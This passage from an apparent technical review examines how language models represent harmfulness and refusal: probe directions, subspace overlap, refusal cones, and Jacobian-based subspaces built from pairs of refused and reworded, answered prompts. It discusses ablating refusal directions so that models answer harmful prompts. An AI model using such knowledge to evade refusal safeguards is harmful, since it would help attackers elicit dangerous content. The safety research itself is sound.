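Gemma-2-2B gave safe responses 96.8% of the time when training started from the SAILS subspace and 87.6% when it started from random values. This suggests that the subspace is useful, but it does not test whether stacked mean differences would work as well. An autoencoder with about 65,000 features gave a rate of 94.6%, lower than one with 16,000. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger autoencoder splits concepts across several features, which would violate their assumption of one feature per concept.

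### Choices that change the result

**Token position.** On Llama-3.1-8B, Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector scored 86.3 with the last token, 84.1 with the average over all tokens and 80.6 with the first token, which can't contain information about the rest of the prompt. The choice of token can change the direction even more than the score. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found two chat-model directions about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, one from the last token and the other from the maximum of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. When the token choice was held fixed, two estimators gave directions only 9 degrees apart on average. Since Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction also came from the end of the chat prompt, part of the 73 degrees may reflect the difference between harm and refusal.

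**Attention output or residual stream.** Shah and colleagues' probes on the attention output were one percentage point more accurate than probes on the residual stream for held-out prompts, and five points more accurate for new datasets (65% against 60%). *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) explains that probing a block's output tests what that output contains, while comparing the residual stream before and after the block tests what the block changes. The mean difference in the residual stream after attention equals the mean difference before it plus the mean difference in the attention output, so a direction found in the attention output alone misses whatever earlier blocks contributed.

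**Harmless comparison set.** Every prompt in AdvBench ends in a full stop, but only 0.1% of the prompts in Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, end in punctuation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that final punctuation alone separates the two datasets almost perfectly, and removed it before estimating any direction. Vocabulary is harder to remove. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases to 84 to 100% accuracy on the datasets they used for probes.

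In an exploratory report submitted to the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed mean differences at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Even near the random starting point, harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones on these directions about 90% of the time. The model had learned almost nothing by then, so the separation must have come from the text itself. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the figure for early checkpoints fell to between 60 and 80%.

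Matched pairs reduce this problem. For example, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* pairs a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors with one about heirloom tomatoes. However, the study kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The harmful prompt is therefore always the refused one, so the labels cannot separate harm from refusal.

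**Category mix.** With a shared harmless set, the mean difference for a mixed dataset is the average of the mean differences for each kind of harm, weighted by their shares of the harmful prompts. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0) for fraud and (0, 1) for violence. An equal mix gives a direction at 45 degrees to both. If 90% of the harmful prompts are about fraud, the direction is only 6 degrees from the fraud direction. The average violent prompt then scores only 0.11 higher than the average harmless one, compared with 0.99 for the average fraud prompt. This direction would mostly separate fraud from harmless prompts, even if its overall accuracy looked good.

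### Stability and shared confounds

A common check on an estimated direction is to recompute it from different data. Mohammad and Bayazıt did this for LDA with five random splits of their training data, using 80% of the prompts each time. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was above 0.97 at every layer they reported, in all four models.

Overlap explains part of the agreement, since two random 80% samples share about four fifths of their prompts. For the mean difference, a similarity of 0.97 between such samples would correspond to about 0.85 between two samples of the same size with no prompts in common. This is still high for vectors with 4,096 entries, so the directions are not just noise.

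But stability only rules out sampling noise. If all the harmful prompts end in a full stop and none of the harmless ones do, every split will contain this difference and give a direction that partly represents punctuation. Collecting more prompts from the same sources makes the direction more stable but no less confounded. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that stylistic or demographic correlations in the training data may affect their directions.

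Changing the source of the training data is a harder test. Training the detector on Aegis, another safety dataset, instead of WildGuardMix lowered its F1 score on HarmBench by 9 to 13 points in the three models tested. The small network was also retrained, so the directions may not account for the whole loss.

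## How many dimensions harmfulness takes, and whether they are separate

Stacking one direction per kind of harm gives a subspace, but it doesn't show how many dimensions harm needs or whether ordinary prompts use the same ones. Two papers from 2025, which used very different tests, seem to disagree about this. Shah and colleagues concluded that the directions for 55 kinds of harm nearly coincide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models.

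### One dimension from 55 probes

Shah and colleagues took 10 prompts for each kind of harm from CategoricalHarmfulQA and compared each kind with the same 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They trained the logistic probes separately at each layer on the attention outputs at every token, and test accuracy never fell below 0.84.

Each probe had only 20 prompts, and a tenth of the data served as the test set. If that tenth were two whole prompts, accuracy could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the test examples were almost certainly individual tokens. If tokens from the same prompt went into both the training and the test set, the test was easier than it looks.

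At each layer, Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 weight vectors and computed their effective rank K, the number of singular directions needed to hold a share τ of the vectors' total squared length. With τ = 0.95, K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. To see how strong this result is, suppose all 55 vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity c. The first singular direction then holds (1 + 54c)/55 of the total squared length, which reaches 0.95 only when c reaches about 0.95, an angle of 18 degrees between vectors. The results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were similar, but K fell to 1 only at lower values of τ.

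The small differences between the Llama probes did not follow the dataset's taxonomy. Shah and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity and compared the groups with the broader categories of harm. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072.

### The effect of a shared harmless set

A shared harmless set can make the directions for unrelated kinds of harm look similar, and it could even produce a rank of 1. For mean differences, suppose the average hidden states for the kinds of harm lie at distance a from their common centre, in orthogonal directions. The harmless average lies at distance b from the centre, in a direction orthogonal to all of those. Any two mean differences then have the cosine similarity

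b² / (a² + b²)

If b equals a, the similarity is 0.5, as in the earlier example with fraud and violence. If b is 4.4 times a, it is 0.95 and the effective rank at τ = 0.95 is 1.

The distance b could be just as large for reasons unrelated to harm, for example if the harmful prompts were all questions, the harmless ones were all instructions, and the model represented that difference strongly. Logistic probes don't follow the formula exactly, but they can use the same difference. A rank of 1 still requires some consistent difference between the two datasets. If all the prompts came from one distribution, sampling error in the shared harmless average would produce a similarity of only about 0.5.

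The probes' highest-scoring words suggest that this difference is partly unrelated to harm. Shah and colleagues ran several probes on 300 prompts from another dataset and listed each probe's top ten words. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman".

### Other directions with the same information

After ablating the old directions, Shah and colleagues trained new probes, which had an average accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for the originals. The new probes' weight vectors were also similar to one another, though less so than the originals', and K reached 1 in every layer only when τ was lowered to 0.84. So at least two sets of directions separate the prompts, each with a low effective rank. Effective rank measures how similar the 55 trained probes are, not how many directions contain information about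 harm.

The number of dimensions also depends on which tokens researchers use. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ablating the direction found at the last token considerably lowered detection accuracy at that token, but changed accuracy by at most two percentage points when the detector used each coordinate's maximum over the prompt's tokens.

The probes' 65% accuracy on new datasets came from a test with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. Shah and colleagues classified each prompt by the highest of its 55 probe scores. Most of the errors were harmful requests classified as safe, especially in the early and late layers. A direction that represented harm in general should easily separate harmful requests from maths problems.

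Ablating only the dominant (first singular) direction raised the share of safe responses from 0.89 to 0.91, as did ablating all 55 directions. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so neither ablation had a detectable effect. Both acted only on the attention outputs of five layers, which left the contributions of other layers in the residual stream.

The ablation may also not have removed the whole subspace. The formula removes one direction at a time, which clears a subspace only if the directions are orthogonal. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, removing the second leaves 95% of what remained in their plane after removing the first.

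Steering along the dominant direction could make every response to the 100 prompts safe. On 200 harmful prompts that an automatic search had rewritten, it reduced the share Llama answered from 94% to 50%, but Qwen still answered all of them. Steering Llama's residual stream instead of its attention outputs brought no consistent improvement.

Steering along a direction can have a large effect even when ablating it has none. Ablation sets a coordinate to zero, which matters only if the model was using its value. Steering can push the coordinate to values that ordinary prompts never produce, so its effect shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the model normally uses it to detect harm. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so the steering formula alone doesn't show whether steering moved the prompts' representations toward harmful, which would make the model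 refuse, or toward harmless.

### Comparing whole sets of prompts

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts occupy a part of the hidden-state space that useful prompts don't. Their useful prompts were competition problems from the MATH dataset. The harmful ones came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech. They ran 5,000 prompts from each source through models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested three versions of each model: the released chat model, one fine-tuned on maths, and one fine-tuned on maths with 20% harmful examples mixed in.

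For each set of prompts, they stacked the hidden states of the last generated token and computed the singular directions. They kept the fewest directions that held a chosen share η of the squared length. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions kept for two sets, k₁ and k₂ in number, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of directions. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. Two planes in three dimensions that meet at right angles share one line and have an overlap of 0.5. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

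If harmful prompts had their own subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues found that all pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but that the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap the most. In some models, one of them overlapped more with the maths problems than with the other harmful set. For the smaller Qwen models, the conclusion also held at every layer, at earlier tokens, and with ordinary harmless prompts in place of the maths problems.

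The models' weights showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the weights along directions that overlapped more with those of maths fine-tuning than with those of the original alignment training. This counts against defences that try to preserve safety by protecting a few weight directions, because those directions also matter for learning other tasks.

### A weak signal among strong ones

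The overlap test compares the directions with the largest squared length, which may not include the direction that separates harmful prompts from useful ones. Suppose the first two coordinates of a hidden state represent a prompt's subject and length, and are uncorrelated, with means of 0 and variances of 100 and 25. The third coordinate is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every useful one, so it separates them perfectly, but it accounts for only 1/126 (0.8%) of the squared length. With η at 0.95, the test keeps only the first two coordinates for both sets and gives an overlap of 1.

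Raising η to 1 keeps all three coordinates for both sets, but the overlap is still 1 because a subspace contains both a vector and its negative. High overlap therefore can't show that harmful and useful prompts are linearly inseparable, since it can occur even when a linear boundary separates them perfectly.

There is some evidence that the harm signal is weak in this sense. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that, across 12 small models, the mean-difference direction was on average 82 degrees from the main axis of variation among harmless prompts. That axis accounts for about 2% of the direction's squared length. When prompts were ranked by their position on the axis, a random harmful prompt ranked above a random harmless one 66% of the time, compared with 64% for a random vector and 97.5% for the mean difference. These results concern only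 the first axis, so a subspace that holds 95% of the squared length could still contain most of the harm direction.

High-variance subspaces are thus a poor place to look for evidence that a model represents harm. They are better suited to testing whether one can remove or freeze a model's strongest directions without affecting ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can find directions with a strong effect on refusal in a given model, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning. The disputed claim is much stronger than any that Shah and colleagues tested.

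### Directions for separate kinds of harm

Maruyama and Pace also compared every kind of harm with harmless prompts from Alpaca, but their directions remained distinct. They used seven BeaverTails categories with 1,000 training prompts each and computed mean differences at layer 15 of Olmo 3 7B. The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were close together. Privacy was the furthest from the rest, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Fine-tuning on example conversations moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but the categories were still separate.

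A shared harmless set therefore doesn't always produce a rank of 1. The two studies differ in model, estimator, number of prompts and place of measurement, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Much of the arrangement in Olmo was already visible before training and so must come partly from the text itself, which weakens that result. The geometry changed most in the first 100,000 training steps and was fairly stable afterwards.

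*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* used matched pairs of prompts instead of the shared set. The study computed a mean difference for each of 11 categories and a general one from all categories together. From each category's mean difference, it subtracted the projection onto the general direction, leaving a residual orthogonal to that direction at that layer. It then added the residuals to the hidden states of harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm.

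If harm took only one dimension, the residuals should have no effect on the answer. In all three models tested, the residual for hate and violence and the one for adult content often changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Four others had smaller effects, and the remaining five had little or none. Ranking the categories by effect gave nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. These results are good evidence for more than one dimension, because the test used matched prompts and measured the model's own judgement. But most residuals also made the hidden states more similar to the general harm direction in later layers, so directions that are orthogonal at one layer may contribute to the same judgement in later ones.

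### Cones of refusal directions

Research on refusal has gone further in counting dimensions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They required two things of each direction. Adding more of it must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones. They trained orthogonal unit vectors b₁ to b_N by gradient descent so that every direction in the set

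{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : all λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero}

met these requirements. The set is a cone and not a subspace, because a subspace would also contain −b₁, and adding −b₁ should make refusal less likely.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked badly, and in smaller models this happened at fewer dimensions. They suggest that larger models have room for more distinct directions because their hidden states are larger, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

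But a single mechanism could produce a cone with several dimensions. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction g. Four orthogonal vectors can each lie at 60 degrees to g, and every non-negative combination of them is at least as close to g as they are, so adding any of these directions makes refusal more likely. Ablating one of the four removes a quarter of a hidden state's component along g, if the state has no other component in their span. This may be enough to change some replies. This geometry would also explain why the vectors at the edge of the cone tend to lose their effect first, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

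Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions act separately. They found that orthogonal directions can still interact, since ablating one changed how strongly later layers expressed another. They therefore call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the mean difference. This is evidence for several mechanisms but doesn't prove they exist, because ablating more vectors would also remove more of a single direction. They note that they trained all the directions on the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

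*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared mean differences for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of impossible or incomplete requests. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. Since most categories shared a harmless set, even unrelated categories could have produced similar values. Steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way. But ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

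The number of dimensions may also depend on how a model learned to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the low-dimensional refusal subspace of a small OLMo 2 model to training replies that repeatedly opened with the same words. More varied openings could raise the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A low rank for refusal may therefore reflect the wording of the training data more than a unified concept of refusal.

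### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of stacked directions | Whether estimates for different kinds of harm agree | Agreement caused by a shared harmless set, and other directions with the same information |
| Retraining after ablation | Whether other directions also separate the prompts | Whether the model uses any of them |
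| Subspace overlap | Whether sets of prompts differ in their strongest directions | Weak signals, and opposite positions along a shared direction |
| Steering, including cone searches | Whether the model responds to a direction | Whether ordinary prompts vary along it, and whether several directions act through one mechanism |
| Ablation | Whether the model depends on a direction where researchers remove it | Copies of the information in other directions or layers |

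None of these tests shows how many dimensions harm has. The category residuals make a single dimension unlikely at the layers where they were added, but a residual that changes the model's answer could still share a mechanism with the other residuals. Counting the dimensions would require measuring how the model's judgement responds to small changes in many directions at once, which derivatives can do.

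## Estimating the subspace from derivatives

Under the sensitivity definition, the gradient of a harm score gives the harmful-semantics subspace. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass and no trained probe. Choosing the score is the hard part. Chen and colleagues use one that measures whether the model answers or refuses.

### The reference construction

Chen and colleagues start from a pair of prompts: a plain harmful prompt that the model refuses, and a reworded or extended version that it answers. A separate safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judges whether a reply is a refusal. They then compute the subspace for the pair in five steps:

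1. Run both prompts and record the score that the model gives each vocabulary token as the first token of its reply. Subtract the refused prompt's scores from the answered prompt's: v = ℓₐ − ℓᵣ.
2. Map this difference to the final hidden state. The scores are ℓ = Wh + b, where h is the last token's hidden state after the final normalisation and W is the output matrix. The corresponding direction is g = Wᵀv.
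3. Build a matrix Y with g in the last token's row and zeros in all the others, and scale it to length one. Y is the target-behaviour direction, and it points from refusing towards answering.
4. Pull Y back to the token embeddings of the plain prompt: G = JᵀY.
5. Take the line through G as the harmful-semantics subspace. If the reworded prompt has tokens with no counterpart in the plain one, add a row of zeros to G for each.

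Step 4 takes only one backward pass, because G is the gradient of the inner product between Y and the final hidden states.

For example, suppose the toy block that maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂², x₂) outputs the scores for "Sure" and "Sorry", with 3 added to the second. The plain prompt (1, 1) gets the scores 2 and 4, so the model refuses. The reworded prompt (1, −2) gets 5 and 1, so it answers. The difference v between the scores is (3, −3), and scaling it to unit length gives Y = (0.71, −0.71). Pulling Y back to (1, 1) gives (0.71, 0.71), so the subspace is the line spanned by (1, 1), and changes along (1, −1) count as harm-preserving.

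The example also shows that the result is local. By the gradient, raising x₂ favours answering, yet the answered prompt has a lower x₂. As x₂ decreases from 1, the gap between the output numbers, x₁ + x₂² − x₂, falls from 1 to 0.75 at x₂ = 0.5, then rises to 7 at x₂ = −2.

With only one score, the subspace is one-dimensional by construction, which tells us nothing about how many dimensions harm takes.

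### What the target-behaviour direction contains

The constant b cancels in step 1, so v = W(hₐ − hᵣ) and g = WᵀW(hₐ − hᵣ). The target-behaviour direction is the difference between two final hidden states, reweighted by the output matrix. It reflects everything that differs between the two predictions. For example, if the reworded prompt asks for a story, words that often open stories get higher scores and contribute to g, even if they are unrelated to refusal.

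Every vocabulary token also counts equally in v, including the thousands the model would almost never produce. Adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes v, and usually g as well. Contrasting a few typical openings of answers with a few typical openings of refusals would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the openings.

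Another problem is that the estimated subspace depends on the reworded prompt, whereas in the theory U(X) depends only on the model and the input X. Two rewordings of the same plain prompt give two different vectors v, and so generally two different harmful-semantics subspaces for the same input. Chen and colleagues describe their choices as specific to each pair. Measuring the angles between the lines obtained from different rewordings of one plain prompt would be a simple check on the method.

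### The assumption and its circularity

Chen and colleagues assume that the model refuses the plain prompt mainly because the prompt's meaning is harmful. They base this assumption on Zhou and colleagues' argument that safety training links refusal to a distinction that base models already make.

If the assumption is wrong, the line points in the wrong direction. Suppose x₁ is how dangerous the requested act is, x₂ is how hostile the wording is, and refusal depends on x₁ + x₂. The construction gives the line through (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the true harm direction (1, 0). A change along (1, −1) would then count as harm-preserving, even though it makes the request more dangerous. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, since Zhao and colleagues could steer a model towards refusal without changing its answer about whether the prompt was harmful.

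Even if the assumption is right, the construction can't test it. A refusal-escape direction is the part of G that lies outside the harmful-semantics subspace. At the plain prompt, the subspace is the line through G, so no part of G lies outside it and the refusal-escape direction is zero. It would be zero for any model, even one that refused every prompt containing the word "kill" and had no representation of harm. Chen and colleagues say that the value is zero by construction and use it only as a baseline.

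A second result is built in, because the rows of zeros in step 5 make any change to the added tokens orthogonal to the subspace. Any such change therefore counts as harm-preserving, even if the added words make the request harmless. Both built-in results affect how to interpret Chen and colleagues' findings with this subspace.

Chen and colleagues accept the circularity to avoid depending on the validity of a probe or a sparse autoencoder. They want future work to include more independent estimates of the subspace, as well as comparisons with rewordings that the model still refuses and with rewordings of benign prompts.

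Derivatives could also provide a more independent estimate. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the difference between the scores for "Certainly" and "No" measures the model's judgement of harm. One backward pass would give the gradient of this difference with respect to the instruction's tokens. Measuring the angle between this gradient and G would test the assumption directly, although the appended question also changes the context in which the model processes the instruction.

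Such a test is computationally feasible. Chen and colleagues' full experiment on 100 prompt pairs from one rewriting method took 18 hours on a single A100 GPU for Qwen3-4B, 22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 30 for Gemma-3-4B, 33 for Qwen3-14B and 50 for Gemma-3-12B, or 11 to 30 minutes per pair. Most of this time probably went to following each pair along the path between its prompts and separating the contributions of the model's components, because estimating the subspace takes only one backward pass.

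### Averaging over prompts: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian in step 4 belongs to one prompt. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses an average instead. For each layer ℓ it has one matrix,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ. The average runs over prompts, over tokens t, and over the tokens t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects that attention carries to later tokens. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. The rows of WJ_ℓ give each word's direction at layer ℓ, and those for words related to harm would span one possible harmfulness subspace.

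Gurnee and colleagues estimated the average from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pre-training. For a model with 4,096 output coordinates, this takes about four million backward passes, which can be run in batches and each cover all layers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, followed this procedure for Qwen3.6-27B in about three hours on at most three B200 GPUs. Far fewer sequences may be enough. With only 10, Gurnee and colleagues' lens was already better than two older methods at recovering concepts that a model uses to work out an answer but doesn't write down.

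Researchers average Jacobians over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use of that direction in the prompt. For many purposes, only the general tendency matters. But the sensitivity definition lets the subspace vary from prompt to prompt, and averaging removes this variation. If the gradient of harm is (2, 1) for one prompt and (2, −1) for another, the average is (2, 0), which loses the second coordinate even though harm depends on it in both prompts.

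How much information averaging loses depends on how similar the prompts' gradients are. If the gradients for many prompts all had length one and pairwise cosine similarities of 0.2, their average would have a length of about 0.45 and a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with each gradient. The average would be a poor estimate of any one gradient, but a better one than another prompt's gradient. Shafran and Geva compared a concept's directions across contexts and found similarities of at most about 0.2 for most models.

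Wang and Reid found that the losses add up over many layers. When they used an average Jacobian to cross 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the readout's top word matched the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. But some specific information survived. In a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they could still recover the word "Italy" after the same 39 layers. They conclude that a few directions on which the prompts agree survive the averaging while the rest cancel out, but they did not test whether harm is among the surviving directions.

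Mackey and colleagues compared average Jacobians with exact ones computed for each prompt in three models. They measured the rank of a known intermediate concept in the readout and the KL divergence between the readout and the model's actual prediction, where lower is better for both.

| Model | Concept rank, average | Concept rank, exact | KL divergence, average | KL divergence, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
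| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 466 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 461 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 24 | 187 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The ranks are medians, averaged over six sets of tasks. Exact Jacobians came closer to the model's prediction in all three models. Average Jacobians ranked the concept higher in two models and about the same in Qwen, although exact ones put it in first place more often in Qwen and OLMo. The KL results support using the prompt's own Jacobian to study why a model refuses that prompt, as Chen and colleagues do. The average is more useful for finding what a direction usually means.

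The average also depends on hidden states that the network never produces, so the model's behaviour does not determine the lens's readout.

### Estimating which directions are possible

A gradient gives the sensitivity to every small change in the hidden state, including changes that no text would produce. Mackey and colleagues treat the hidden states that text produces at a given layer as a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full hidden-state space. The tangent space at a hidden state contains the directions that stay on this surface to first order. The normal space contains the directions orthogonal to the tangent space.

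Two methods estimate the tangent space. The push-forward method takes the 128 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the current token's, finds the main axes along which these embeddings vary, and multiplies the axes by the Jacobian from the embeddings to the chosen layer. It does the same for the 15 preceding tokens, then keeps enough singular directions to account for 99% of the squared length. The nearest-neighbour method searches a corpus for the 128 hidden states at the chosen layer that are closest to the current one, then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to them, again with a 99% threshold.

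The push-forward describes how hypothetical changes to the prompt would move the hidden state, and computing it requires only the prompt and the model's weights. PCA uses hidden states that the model actually reached, so it can pick up shapes that first appear in the middle layers, such as the circle for days of the week. But PCA would need an impractically large corpus to be accurate in a space with thousands of dimensions.

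Mackey and colleagues tested both methods on a small network whose geometry they could work out. Its hidden states had 16 dimensions, and it learned two tasks at once: adding two numbers modulo 53, and reproducing a list of eight numbers, only two of which were nonzero. They set one task's inputs to zero while varying the other's, and found that addition used four dimensions and reproduction used eight.

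Projecting a hidden state onto its tangent space should affect the two tasks differently. The network represented addition with points on circles around zero, and the tangent to such a circle is at right angles to the point itself. At (0.6, 0.8), for example, the tangent direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the inner product of the two is zero. The projection should therefore remove the information about addition. It should preserve the information about the list of eight numbers, which lay along straight lines from zero, because the tangent to such a line points along the line itself.

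With the push-forward method, projecting onto the tangent space preserved the reproduction task almost perfectly and reduced addition to chance, while projecting onto the normal space preserved addition and badly damaged reproduction. PCA gave a noisier separation because some of the nearest neighbours came from other parts of the surface.

Mackey and colleagues point out that this was an easy case, with few dimensions, enough room for the two tasks to be orthogonal, and nearly perfect circles. Full-sized language models have no known tangent space to compare with, and the two methods can disagree. In OLMo-2 7B, the two estimates overlapped barely more than random subspaces would. PCA's tangent space contained about 98% of the hidden state's squared length, so projecting onto it changed almost nothing. Mackey and colleagues suspect that the push-forward estimate is poor for this model, although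 it was the better method in the small network.

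## How the subspace is carried from layer to layer

The harmful-semantics subspace consists of changes to a prompt's token embeddings, while the target-behaviour direction belongs to the final hidden states. To compare them, Chen and colleagues push the subspace forward through every step of the model and pull the target-behaviour direction back. The calculation distinguishes two ways refusal can depend on something other than harm.

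### The propagation rule

Divide the model into T steps, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian of step t at this prompt, with the hidden states of all tokens joined into one vector. Pushing every direction in the subspace forward through each step gives the propagation rule:

U₀ = U(X), Uₜ₊₁ = JₜUₜ

The last subspace, U_T, contains the changes in the final hidden states that small input changes in U(X) produce.

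The subspace's dimension can fall from one layer to the next but never rise, because if r vectors span Uₜ, their push-forwards span Uₜ₊₁. The dimension falls when Jₜ sends some nonzero direction in Uₜ to zero. The line that Chen and colleagues use in their experiments therefore either stays a line through every layer or collapses to zero. If a model spreads information about harm over several independent directions in its later layers, the propagated line can't represent them all.

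### One pre-norm layer

For a pre-norm layer, the rule gives one subspace after each of the six steps:

| Step | Subspace after the step |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | U_P = J_N U_X |
| Attention | U_O = J_Attn U_P |
| Residual addition | U_Z = (I + J_Attn J_N) U_X |
| Second normalisation | U_Q = J_N′ U_Z |
| MLP | U_M = J_MLP U_Q |
| Second residual addition | U_X′ = (I + J_MLP J_N′) U_Z |

After the last layer, the final normalisation gives U_T. Gemma 3 models have two more normalisations per layer, one after attention and one after the MLP. Chen and colleagues treat these the same way.

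RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 divides a token's vector z by ρ = √(|z|²/d + ε), where d is the number of entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its Jacobian is

J_N = (1/ρ)(I − zzᵀ/(dρ²))

If we ignore ε, the bracket removes the radial part of a change, which lies along z, and the factor 1/ρ scales the rest. For z = (3, 4), ρ is 3.54. A change along (3, 4) vanishes because scaling z, for example to (6, 8), leaves the normalised vector the same. A change at right angles to z, along (−4, 3), keeps its direction and is multiplied by 0.283. The change (1, 0) has both parts, so it becomes 0.283 × (0.64, −0.48) = (0.18, −0.14). Unequal gains change the direction of the result further.

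The model normalises each token separately, which removes changes that only rescale that token's activation vector (radial changes). The subspace loses a dimension only if it contains a change that is radial for every token at once. LayerNorm also removes changes that raise all of a token's entries equally.

Inside a layer, the residual stream preserves the radial part because it carries the unnormalised vector. Suppose a single token's vector X grows by 10%. The normalised input to attention stays the same, and so does the attention output O, but the sum Z = X + O becomes 1.1X + O. Unless O is parallel to X, this change is not purely radial for Z, so the next normalisation passes some of it on. The final normalisation has no residual connection around it, so the radial part it removes is lost.

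Attention spreads a change to later tokens. A head's output for token i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼWpⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, pⱼ is that token's normalised vector, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. A small change in the vectors pⱼ alters this by

Σⱼ aᵢⱼWδpⱼ + Σⱼ δaᵢⱼWpⱼ

The first sum copies the change to token i. The second comes from the shift in the attention weights. Suppose the last token gives "lock" a weight of 0.25 and itself a weight of 0.75. A change δ in the vector for "lock" adds 0.25Wδ to the last token's output. If δ also raises the head's score for "lock" by 0.1, the weight rises by about 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.019. This adds 0.019 times the difference between the two tokens' value terms, and the direction of that difference does not depend on the direction of δ. A harm-related change to one word thus changes many tokens, each in a different direction, but together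 these changes form a single direction in the joint space of all tokens.

The MLP's Jacobian depends on the token's vector, so it maps the subspace differently for different prompts. For example, suppose a toy MLP turns (x, y) into (0, max(x, 0)), with no normalisation before it. Its Jacobian maps the change (1, 0) to (0, 1) when the token's vector is (1, 0), but to zero when the vector is (−1, 0).

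Residual addition then adds each change to the change that it caused in the block's output. If J_F is the Jacobian of the whole branch, including its normalisation, the new subspace is

(I + J_F)U = {u + J_F u : u in U}

The block adds each change u to its own image J_F u. In the toy block at (1, 0), this turns the line through (1, 0) into the line through (1, 1). The two branches together span the whole plane, including (0, 1), which no input change in U can produce. The squared length of u + J_F u is |u|² + 2⟨u, J_F u⟩ + |J_F u|², so the addition can lengthen or shorten a change, depending on the middle term. If J_F u = −u, the block removes the direction from the residual stream.

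### Leakage and terminal sources

The pull-back starts from the target-behaviour direction Y at the final hidden states and runs the other way:

G_T = Y, Gₜ = JₜᵀGₜ₊₁

Gₜ measures how sensitive the target behaviour is to each small change at step t. Chen and colleagues split Gₜ into Aₜ, its projection onto the propagated subspace, and Rₜ, the remainder. At the input, R₀ is the refusal-escape direction.

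To see where R₀ comes from, pull both parts back through one step:

Gₜ = JₜᵀAₜ₊₁ + JₜᵀRₜ₊₁

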